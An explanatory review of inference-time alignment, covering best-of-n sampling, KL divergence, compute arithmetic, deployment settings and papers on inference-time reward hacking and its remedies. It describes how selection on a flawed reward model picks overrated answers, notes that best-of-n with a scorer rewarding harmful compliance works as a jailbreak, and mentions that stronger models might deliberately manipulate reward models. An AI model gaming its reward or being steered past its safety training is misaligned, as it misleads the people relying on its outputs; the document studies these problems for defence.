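# Aligning AI models with inference compute, and what compute thresholds and pre-release tests miss

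## Training compute, inference compute and what can be set after release

Inference-time alignment is the practice of improving a trained AI model's behaviour by using more computation on each answer, without changing the model. Whoever runs the model can generate several answers and keep the best one, search among partial answers, or have the model criticise and revise its own draft. These choices come after training, and many come after release. However, several laws on advanced AI use the amount of training computation to decide which models they cover, and developers test models for safety before release. Whether such laws and tests miss behaviour that someone sets later is an open question in AI governance.

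Suppose many people ask a released language model whether they can take two particular painkillers together, and one in five of its answers includes a warning about other medicines (the numbers are invented). A company that shows users the first answer will show them the warning 20% of the time. A second company uses the same model without retraining it, but generates sixteen answers to each question, has a separate program score them, and shows users the top one. If the program always ranks answers with the warning above those without it, users miss the warning only when all sixteen answers lack it. The probability of that is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3%, so the second company's users see the warning about 97% of the time.

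*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 paper on AI governance, starts from the premise that the same model gives qualitatively different outputs depending on the inference budget, meaning the number of samples, tokens or dollars allowed for one task.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a very large formula containing numbers called weights, or parameters, usually billions of them. Training sets their values. Given the text so far, the formula produces a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This random drawing is called sampling, and because of it, asking the same question sixteen times can produce sixteen different answers.

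Temperature controls how random the draw is. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. Low temperatures make the answers more alike, so drawing sixteen of them is less useful.

### Scores, and how far the answers have moved

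The reference model is the model without any added selection, search or revision. In the painkiller case, the first company uses the reference model alone. The second company's scorer is a reward model, which scores answers as a stand-in for human judgement. Its score is the proxy reward, which approximates the true reward, the quality people actually want. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, say the two differ because good human labels are scarce and aims such as safety are hard to turn into a number. Reward hacking occurs when proxy reward rises while true reward falls.

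True reward is hard to measure because a person would have to judge every answer carefully. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues instead treated scores from AlpacaRM, an established reward model based on human preference data, as the true reward. They then trained much smaller scoring models, with 44 million parameters, on AlpacaRM's rankings. This setup makes it possible to score thousands of answers per question. However, its "true reward" is still a stand-in for human judgment, though a better one than the smaller models' scores.

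Researchers also want to know how far a method has pushed the answers away from those of the reference model. The usual measure is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). Write π(*y*) for the probability of answer *y* under the new set-up and π_ref(*y*) for its probability under the reference model. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

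If the two set-ups behave identically, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0. For the painkiller question, all answers with a warning count as one answer and all those without it count as the other. The reference probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, and selecting from sixteen answers changes them to 0.972 and 0.028. The divergence is 0.972 × ln(0.972/0.2) + 0.028 × ln(0.028/0.8), or about 1.44. If the company drew only two answers, the warning would appear 36% of the time and the divergence would be 0.07.

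Now suppose the scorer has a flaw and favors short, confident answers, which leave out the warning. With sixteen draws, the warning almost disappears. The divergence is only about ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, because the reference model already left the warning out of most answers. The harmful change is therefore the smaller of the two by this measure. KL divergence measures how far the answers have moved, but not whether they have improved.

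It is still worth keeping small, other things equal, because hard selection on an imperfect score tends to pick out the answers that the score overrates. Most alignment methods, as Khalaf and colleagues set them out, therefore aim at a compromise. They look for the distribution of answers that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,r_p\,] - \frac{1}{\lambda}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

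where *r*ₚ is the proxy reward and λ sets how much movement a given gain in score can buy. A large λ lets the answers drift far from the reference model in pursuit of a high score. A λ near zero keeps them where they were.

### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is all the operations used to produce a model's weights. Inference compute is the operations used to run the finished model, counted per answer or in total. Both are measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers.

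Two rules of thumb cover most cases, and both go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Passing one token through a model involves roughly one multiplication and one addition for each weight, so a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight ought to change and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. That makes 2*N* + 4*N* = 6*N* per token, and for *D* training tokens:

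$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND \qquad\qquad C_{\text{inference}} \approx 2N \text{ per token}$$

*ÜberWeb* (2026) applies the first rule to a list of openly available models. One of them, Qwen3-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Running the same model takes 2 × (8 × 10⁹), or 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, per token. A 500-token answer therefore takes 8 × 10¹² FLOP, ignoring the short question, and sixteen such answers take 1.3 × 10¹⁴. If the reward model is as large as the model and reads every answer once, it doubles the total, and the second painkiller company uses 32 times as much compute per question as the first. Even so, it would take nearly 7 billion of these sixteen-answer exchanges to match the compute used in training.

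Longer reasoning increases inference compute in the same way. Many current models produce hidden reasoning tokens before the visible answer, and OpenAI puts their number at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands per response. An answer with 500 visible tokens and 20,000 hidden ones takes about 41 times as much compute as the visible part alone. The actual multiple is higher because the 2*N* rule leaves out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. In Kaplan and colleagues' formula, the omitted part is *n*/(12*d*) of the main term, where *n* is the length of the text in tokens and *d* is the internal width of the model. With a width of 4,096, the omitted part is 2% of the main term at 1,000 tokens and about 40% at 20,000.

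A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. *N* should therefore be the number of active parameters, which *Hugging Carbon* (2026) defines as the parameters every token passes through plus those of the selected experts. A model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, needs 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, a tenth of what it would need if all its parameters were active. The training estimate also uses active parameters for *N*.

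These are estimates, and rough ones for secretive developers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page for a large public database of AI models, gives a 90% interval of a factor of 3 either way for confident figures and a factor of 31 either way for speculative ones, including GPT-4's. A FLOP count is also a poor guide to some expenses and delays. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), which applies the 2*N* rule to tokens read as well as written, notes that data transport and storage can add both even where the FLOP count is lower.

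Training now involves a good deal of running the model, so inference during training has to be distinguished from inference at deployment. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, makes this distinction and divides the life of a model into pre-training (learning to predict text), post-training (refinement, often by reinforcement learning) and deployment. In reinforcement learning, the model produces practice answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights towards the better ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one forward pass to generate each practice token, another for the reference model to assign it a probability, and then the full training cost. The total is about 10*N* per token, of which the two forward passes account for 4*N*. All of this is training compute because it is used to set the weights. "Inference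 compute" refers only to running the finished model.

### Who sets what

A released model's deployment configuration is everything that shapes the model's behaviour besides its weights. The developer that trained the model, the company that builds a product on it, and the user all help determine this configuration.

| Part of the configuration | Who usually sets it |
|---|---|
| Top-level rules about which instructions win | Developer |
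| System prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation) | Company building on the model; the developer in its own apps |
| Reasoning effort and mode | Company, or the user where the product offers a choice; developer sets the default |
| Number of answers drawn, and the reward model that picks one | Company; the developer where it sells this as a built-in service |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Company, where the developer permits it |
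| Limit on output length | Company, up to the developer's maximum |
| Tools, memory and document search | Company; the user may connect accounts or files |
| Misuse filters and monitoring | Developer; the company may add its own |
| Substitute model after a refusal | Company |
| The request itself | User |

With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the downloader takes over nearly all of the developer's rows.

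When a company hosts its own model, it keeps some control over most of the settings that can be changed after release. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for conflicting instructions, and OpenAI has ranked its own rules first, then those of the company building on the model, then the user's. Many of the guidelines are defaults that those companies and users may override. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to compromise the model's objectivity on purpose in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but other companies write their own system messages.

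OpenAI's commercial service closely resembles the second painkiller company. A business that uses a GPT-5.6 model can switch it from standard to "pro" mode, in which, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, the model does more work and returns a single final answer. Reasoning effort is a separate setting, with levels that run from none to max on some models. Businesses can't adjust other settings. For example, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires companies to remove temperature from any request that uses reasoning.

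A company can also change its configuration without meaning to. *Effort*, Anthropic's documentation for its effort setting, gives the default as "medium" for Claude Opus 5.5 and "high" for Claude Opus 5. A company that moves to the newer model and leaves the setting blank therefore goes from high to medium. Coding tools can also set the effort level for their users. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, reports that Codex ran GPT-5.5 at medium effort and GPT-5.6-Sol at low, OpenCode requested medium for GPT models, and Pi requested no level and so got the server's default. Comparisons of safety scores across these tools are therefore partly comparisons of effort levels.

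Filters also affect the answer a user gets. OpenAI runs classifiers for cyber and biological misuse while GPT-5.6 is producing its output, and they can pause or block an answer midway. Anthropic runs classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, a company can route a declined request to a different model, in which case the answer comes from different weights.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) expresses behaviour as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the scaffolding around them (prompts, tools, memory and interface) and *C* is the context of use. It gives the example of two clinical assistants with identical weights. One passes on the model's first response, while the other makes the model collect the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything.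 Testing the weights alone cannot distinguish the two. The argument is a logical one and does not estimate how large such differences are in practice.

### Capability and alignment quality

Capability is what a model can do, and alignment quality is whether it does what people want, safely. Evidence of one is not evidence of the other. OpenAI, for example, calls GPT-6 Astra both its most intelligent and its most aligned model. It bases the first claim on results in coding, science and computer use, and the second on traits such as respect for the limits of a task.

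The configuration can affect both, though a score may also change when neither has. *Augur* (2026) tested three versions of Qwen3 models on the same eleven decisions about product releases, which is a very small sample. With the prompt from the working product, they got between six and eight right. With a generic prompt, accuracy fell sharply, and one version went from eight right to none. But the models had mostly failed by naming actions outside the five permitted ones, so the low scores are poor evidence about their judgement.

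*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models across about 60,000 observations. The choice of scaffold, meaning the software around a model, by itself explained 0.5% of the variance in safety scores, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The scaffold figure is a main effect, which is an average, so if a scaffold makes one model safer and another less safe, the two changes cancel. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that changing the scaffold will shift a model's safety by much.

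Extra inference compute has no fixed effect on the balance between capability and alignment quality. Anthropic says that lower effort reduces capability somewhat, and that in long agent tasks at low effort Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check, which a user may care about more than a slightly weaker answer. Ord expects extra inference to help most where a program can verify the solution, as in much of mathematics and coding. Honesty and caution can seldom be checked against a known correct answer, so gains there probably depend more on the quality of the scorer. A company could also generate sixteen answers to a request for malicious code and keep the one that runs best, which would raise capability but lower alignment quality.

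## Best-of-n sampling, its gains and its breaking point

The second painkiller company in the previous section was using best-of-n sampling, which is probably the simplest way to turn inference compute into better answers. It has four steps:

1. Pick a number *n* and a reward model.
2. Send the same request to the reference model *n* times and collect *n* separate answers.
3. Run the reward model on each finished answer to get its proxy reward.
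4. Return the answer with the highest proxy reward and throw the others away.

The company doesn't need to have the model's weights, since all it does is request answers and rank them. It can go from *n* = 4 to *n* = 64 by changing one number in its own software. (Some methods score answers before they are finished, and some developers train on the winning answers so that the model gives similar ones at the first attempt. Plain best-of-n does neither.)

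### What a larger *n* buys

One way to measure the gain is to ask how often the chosen answer outscores a single fresh answer from the reference model. Suppose that no two answers ever get exactly the same score. Draw *n* + 1 answers and set one of them aside as the fresh one. All of them come from the same model, so each has the same 1/(*n* + 1) chance of having the top score. The fresh answer wins only if it is the top one. The chosen answer therefore wins with probability

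$$1-\frac{1}{n+1}=\frac{n}{n+1}$$

This argument doesn't depend on the quality of the reward model. A reward model that gave random scores would also produce an 80% win rate at *n* = 4, because the formula measures wins by the reward model's own scores.

A similar argument gives the KL divergence. Replace each answer's score with its percentile *u* among the reference model's answers, running from 0 to 1. A single answer is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of *n* answers lands below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ, so its probability density is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density over the chosen answers. The average of ln *u* for the best of *n* is −1/*n*, and so

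$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

| *n* | Win rate on the proxy | KL formula | Generation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 1× |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 4× |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 | 16× |
| 64 | 98.5% | 3.17 | 64× |

Raising *n* from 1 to 4 increases the win rate by 30 percentage points, while raising it from 16 to 64 adds about four.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound, and that *n*/(*n* + 1) is an upper bound on the win rate. Ties between answers can push the true values below these bounds. In the painkiller example there were in effect only two answers, with the warning and without it, and the divergence at *n* = 16 was 1.44, compared with 1.84 from the formula. The win rate,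 counting a tie as half a win, was 89% rather than 94%. With two equally likely answers, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, however large *n* gets, while the formula grows without limit.

The formula is close to exact when the model is very unlikely to give the same answer twice, as with most long answers. But when Beirami and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 9B model questions like "What is the capital of France?", which tend to get the same answer each time, the formula was already loose at around *n* = 20. The error is reassuring, since best-of-n moves answers less than the formula suggests.

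Beirami and colleagues also compared best-of-n with a similar method, in which the company keeps drawing answers until one passes a fixed score. If one in sixteen of the reference model's answers passes, this takes sixteen draws on average. The win rate is then 96.9%, slightly better than best-of-16, but the divergence from the reference model is 2.77, compared with at most 1.84 for best-of-16. For a given divergence, best-of-n came close to the highest win rate any method can reach. But the formulas apply equally to any scorer. With a scorer that rewards harmful compliance, they point out, best-of-n becomes an effective way to jailbreak a model, meaning to get past its safety training.

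### Why true reward can fall

Khalaf and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value the most, and so tends to overpay. Picking the highest of *n* proxy rewards has the same bias, which grows with *n*.

Overestimation on its own doesn't make a large *n* harmful, though. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through the case where the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. The share of any gain in score that is real is then

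$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the gain in score is real, so the company still gets better outputs by raising *n*.

True reward falls only if the reward model is worse at judging the answers it scores highest than at judging ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model can learn that longer is better without limit, and it will then give its highest scores to answers far longer than anyone wants. Ordinary sampling rarely produces such answers, but best-of-n with a large *n* is more likely to generate one and select it.

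An invented example shows how small the flaw can be. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers are bad. The reward model puts 19 out of 20 of these below every good answer, as it should, but the twentieth outscores every good answer. These blind-spot answers make up 0.05% of everything the model produces. Best-of-n returns a bad answer if at least one of the *n* draws is a blind-spot answer, or if all *n* are ordinary bad ones:

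$$P(\text{bad}) = \left(1-0.9995^{\,n}\right) + 0.0095^{\,n}$$

| *n* | Chance of returning a bad answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 0.8% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |

Sampling a second answer removes nearly all the ordinary bad ones. After that, each extra sample mostly adds another chance of drawing a bad answer that the scorer fails to catch. At *n* = 20, the company pays twenty times as much as at *n* = 1 for the same level of safety.

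This reward model would look excellent in most tests. Given one good answer and one bad one, it ranks them correctly 95% of the time, and it gets only about one in a thousand random pairs of answers badly wrong. Testing the underlying model alone wouldn't help much. A tester who draws one answer to each of 1,000 questions will find about ten bad answers, but there is a 61% chance that none of them is a blind-spot answer. A company using *n* = 100 would show a blind-spot answer to one user in twenty.

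### Measurements of the peak

The first careful measurements date from 2022, when Gao and colleagues ran the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. As with AlpacaRM in the previous section, a reward model stood in for human judges. This one had 6 billion parameters, and it labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one to which it gave the higher score. The researchers trained much smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then ran best-of-n with each small model and had the large one score the winners. The large model's score rose and then fell, along the curve

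$$R = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

Here α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β how quickly errors reduce the gain. The curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at *d* = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of *n*, the decline is very gradual as *n* increases. If the peak came at *n* = 19, the gain would not disappear entirely until around *n* = 8,000.

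They chose the curve using results up to *n* = 1,000, then found that it still fitted up to *n* = 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more selection. Reward models of every size did barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from selection because it started out better, but it peaked at almost the same divergence.

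The experiment used a stand-in for human judgement, and its language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned that stronger models might do so and break the pattern.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models to study how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores. The proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and learned from *M* = 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, the researchers drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest true reward at any *n*.

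That peak grew extremely slowly, in line with √(ln *M*). Raising √(ln *M*) from 3 to 4 means going from about 8,000 comparisons to nearly 9 million. For the smallest proxy, the curve explained 99% of the variation, while a straight line in *M* explained 57%. Plain ln *M* did almost as well there, so it is more certain that the growth is slow than that it follows a square root. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

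Aouad and colleagues also have a theory of how far to push best-of-*n* sampling. In a simplified model where the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve, the recommended divergence should rise with the logarithm of *M*, the number of comparisons. Divergence also rises with the logarithm of *n*, so a company with twice as many comparisons can use roughly twice as large an *n* before it optimizes too far, though the gain in quality is likely to be small.

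Both experiments used a model to stand in for the truth. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested best-of-n on tasks with known correct answers, so its accuracy scores don't depend on a proxy for human judgement. It used a small Llama model and an openly available reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy reached 79.3% at the best *n* but fell to 71.5% at *n* = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The reward model had been trained on different kinds of text, and with a stronger one accuracy would presumably have started to fall at a larger *n*.

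### Choosing where to stop

Khalaf and colleagues define inference-time reward hacking for methods with a setting, such as *n*, that controls how hard they select. Raising this setting must increase both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence. Hacking occurs if there is a value, which they call the hacking threshold, beyond which expected true reward is lower than at the threshold itself.

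They also give a theorem that, for best-of-n and similar methods, expected true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as optimization increases. That would make the threshold easy to find. As stated, though, the theorem seems too broad, because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 50th and 60th percentiles or in the top 1%, and 0 otherwise. Expected true reward is then 0.11 at *n* = 1, 0.13 at *n* = 2, 0.09 at *n* = 7 and 0.63 at *n* = 100, so it turns twice. Real reward models may well not produce this pattern, but someone who finds one turning point should still check for others.

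Their method for finding the threshold, HedgeTune, needs a batch of answers that have both proxy scores and true scores. It turns the proxy scores into percentiles and then solves for the *n* at which a slightly larger *n* would make no difference to expected true reward. Writing *r*ₜ(*u*) for the true reward at percentile *u*, the condition is

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{\,n-1}\,du = 0$$

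The middle factor is positive for answers near the top and negative for the rest, changing sign at about the 94th percentile when *n* = 16. Raising *n* slightly moves probability from answers below that point to answers above it. The threshold is the value of *n* at which this shift stops raising the average true score. Calibration happens only once, so the true scores can come from a stronger reward model or an AI judge that is too expensive to run on every request.

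An alternative to limiting *n* is to select less greedily. Soft best-of-n also draws and scores *n* answers, but then picks one at random, giving answer *i* the probability

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

With three answers scoring 1, 2 and 4, and λ = 1, the top answer has an 84% chance of being returned. At λ = 0.5 this drops to 63%. At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, which is the same as sampling from the reference model, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. λ has the same role as in the trade-off between score and divergence in the previous section, and soft best-of-n approximates the solution to that trade-off. It has two settings to tune, *n* and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, a variant with only one setting, which runs best-of-n with a random *n*. When the proxy scores are evenly spread, Best-of-Poisson's divergence is within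 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same expected proxy reward.

They tested this in two ways. In the first, they took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy agree with the true reward everywhere except among the top-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around *n* = 50 onwards. The second test used the small trained proxies from the previous section, on 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. Where hacking appeared, the tuned settings stopped at the peak of the true reward. In some runs the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, and there the best λ was 0, which means not using the reward model. The second test is better evidence of what happens in practice, because the first deliberately placed the proxy's flaw where greedy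 selection does the most damage.

### Repairing the score

Other remedies change the score itself. Yu and colleagues lower the scores of unusual answers, reasoning that a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers from the language model. The prediction tends to be less accurate on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the score. Calculating this penalty takes about as much compute as running the reward model a second time. The table shows accuracy in percent at the best *n* and at *n* = 512.

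| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

The small network was trained only on GSM8K problems, so its gains on the other two sets are encouraging. More surprisingly, the last column shows that on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, choosing the most typical answer worked better than combining typicality with the reward model's score. Part of the remedy's success on those tasks must therefore come from overriding a reward model that was of little use there. The remedy would also do little about a blind-spot answer that looks typical.

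In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) combine several reward models and calibrate each one's weight, since an answer that exploits one model may not exploit the others. They report more robustness with no loss of alignment performance. Capping the reward helped in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), though in a method that scores text token by token as the model writes it.

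### The dispute over optimality

Two mathematical papers that share an author, Adam Block, differ on whether a company that has found the best *n* could do better with the same reward model by choosing among the answers in some other way.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure success by expected true reward. They assume that the reward model's squared error, averaged over the reference model's answers, is ε². They also need a measure of how hard good answers are to find, which they call coverage. Compare the reference model with an ideal model, take the ratio of the probabilities that the two give to each answer, and average that ratio over the ideal model's answers. If the ideal model always includes the painkiller warning and the reference model includes it 20% of the time, the coverage number *C* is 5. For rewards between 0 and 1, best-of-n falls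 short of the ideal by at most about

$$\frac{C\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

up to constant factors. The first term shrinks as *n* grows, because good answers turn up more often. The second grows, because errors do too. For a given average error, the most damaging flaw is one that affects about one answer in *n*, since it is then common enough to turn up in most batches and rare enough to be large.

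Even with the best choice of *n*, the shortfall can still be of the order of ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves the order of ε. If ε is 0.001, that is 0.01 compared with 0.001, ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues provide a method that achieves the smaller shortfall. It computes a cut-off from the scores of a first batch of answers. It then goes through a second batch, accepts each answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off, and returns the first one accepted. A setting β controls how selective this is. Even an answer with an extremely high score becomes at most roughly 1/β times as likely as it was under the reference model, no matter how many answers the company draws. On GSM8K, the performance of best-of-n rose and then fell as usual, while that of the new method levelled off.

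Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to analyzing best-of-n in terms of squared error and a numerical true reward. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-n picks. Reward models mostly learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, and people who evaluate chatbots mostly report how often one beats another, so it is unclear whether a numerical true reward exists outside tasks with right and wrong answers. They therefore measure success by the true win rate against the reference model, and the reward model's error by the share of random answer pairs it misorders.

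On these terms, best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Their bound also has one term that rises with *n* and one that falls, so reward hacking remains, but no other way of choosing among sampled answers does substantially better in the worst case. They also show that the method of Huang and colleagues can be worse on win rate by an arbitrarily large factor. When answers are simply right or wrong, the two measures agree, and Huang and colleagues had also found tuned best-of-n to be optimal in that case.

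Sriraman and Block then offer a variant that they say provably eliminates reward hacking, in the sense that performance doesn't decay as the number of answers grows. It draws *N* answers, keeps the top *N*/*M* by score, and returns one of those at random. With *N* = 1,600 and *M* = 16, the company picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring answers. *M* controls how selective the method is, and a larger *N* only makes the result more precise. Blind spots remain, however. In the invented example with *M* = 20, the blind-spot answers are 0.05% of all answers and all of them land in the top 5%, so the variant returns one about 1% of the time. That rate stays the same for any large *N*, whereas ordinary best-of-n reaches 39% at *n* = 1,000. Someone still has to choose *M*, and Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where this kind of stability isn't needed.

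Which measure to use depends on how bad the worst answers are. If the reward model in the invented example ranks everything correctly except the blind-spot answers, which are really the worst of all, the true win rate peaks at 95.7% when *n* = 44. But the chance of returning a bad answer is then 2.2%, more than double the reference model's. A win rate counts a dangerous answer as one loss, the same as a slightly clumsy one. Choosing *n* = 44 is sensible if a bad answer is merely dull, but *n* = 2 is much better if a bad answer tells someone to take a harmful combination of medicines. Sriraman and Block's argument seems stronger for ordinary chat quality, while expected true reward is the more suitable measure for safety, provided that someone can put a number on the harm.

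Both results also assume that someone can set *n*, β or *M* well, which requires some knowledge of true reward. Huang and colleagues concede that it may be impossible in practice to know when best-of-n starts to do damage, especially for each question. A one-time calibration like HedgeTune gives one setting, based on an average over many questions. That setting applies only to the model and reward model that produced the scores, so a company that updates either has to calibrate again.

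## Reranking, guided decoding and search

Best-of-n ranks finished answers by a single score. A company can also rank answers by several scores, and it can score them while the model is still writing, which lets it stop weak answers early and give promising ones more of the compute budget.

### Combining several scorers

Suppose the second painkiller company scores helpfulness with a reward model and safety with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as safe and unsafe. The table below gives three invented answers' scores out of 10. The last three columns are weighted averages of the two scores, and each heading gives the weight on safety.

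| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a confident yes, with doses and no warning | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| B: a yes, with doses and a warning | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| C: no answer, only advice to ask a pharmacist | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 8.4 |

A wins at a weight of 0.2, B at 0.5 and C at 0.8. Most people would probably want B, but it wins only if the weight is between 0.4 and about 0.56.

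The company could instead use a veto, discarding every answer below a minimum safety score and returning the most helpful one left. A minimum of 5 selects B, and a minimum of 7 selects C. If no answer passes, the company needs a fallback, such as refusing or generating a new batch of answers. A veto can select answers that no weighting would. If B's helpfulness were 5, at least one of A and C would beat it at every weight, but B would still win with a minimum safety score of 5.

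*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules on a set of safety test prompts. A cost model assigned penalties to unsafe text, and an answer counted as safe if its total penalty stayed within a fixed limit. With best-of-200 on Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, a weighted sum kept 54% of answers within the limit and a veto kept 60%. On Beaver-7B-v3, which had safety training, the figures were 86% and 98%. The veto's answers also scored higher for helpfulness on both models. The weighted sum still had the lower average penalty, because it gave up helpfulness to reduce penalties even on answers already within the limit. The comparison favours the veto, which enforces the same limit that the test measures.

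A third option is to have a language model judge the candidates according to written instructions. Unlike fixed weights, a judge can treat a missing warning as serious in a medical answer and trivial in a recipe. However, nobody can directly inspect how much weight it gives each criterion, and a small edit to its instructions may change which answers users see.

### Steering an unfinished answer

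Best-of-16 generates sixteen full answers and discards fifteen. Guided decoding avoids some of this waste by scoring the answer while the model is still writing it. The scores come from a value function, which takes the question and the answer so far and estimates the reward the finished answer would get if the reference model wrote the rest. For example, "Yes, you can take both" may have a low value if the reference model usually stops there without giving the warning.

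Write *x* for the question, *y* for the answer so far, *z* for a possible next token and *V* for the value function. Guided decoding multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by a factor that depends on the value:

$$\pi(z \mid x, y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y)\; e^{V(x,\,y,\,z)/\beta}$$

The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose that after "Yes, you can take both" the reference model gives a full stop a probability of 70% and "but" 30%, and that their values are 0.2 and 0.8. With β = 0.5, the probability of "but" rises to 59%, and with β = 0.2 it rises to 90%. A very large β leaves it at about 30%. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, proved that this rule gives the best trade-off between value and KL divergence for each token taken separately. (Their λ is 1/β.)

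The best trade-off for whole answers needs a slightly different value. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, express it as

$$V_\beta(x,y) = \beta \,\ln \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\,r/\beta}\right]$$

where the average runs over all the ways the reference model might finish the answer, and *r* is the final reward. Suppose one unfinished answer is certain to earn 0.5, and another has an even chance of earning 0 or 1. Their average rewards are the same, but with β = 0.2 the second has a value of 0.86, because later steps can steer towards the good ending. Nobody can compute this exactly for a real model. As Khalaf and colleagues point out, choosing even one token would require a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

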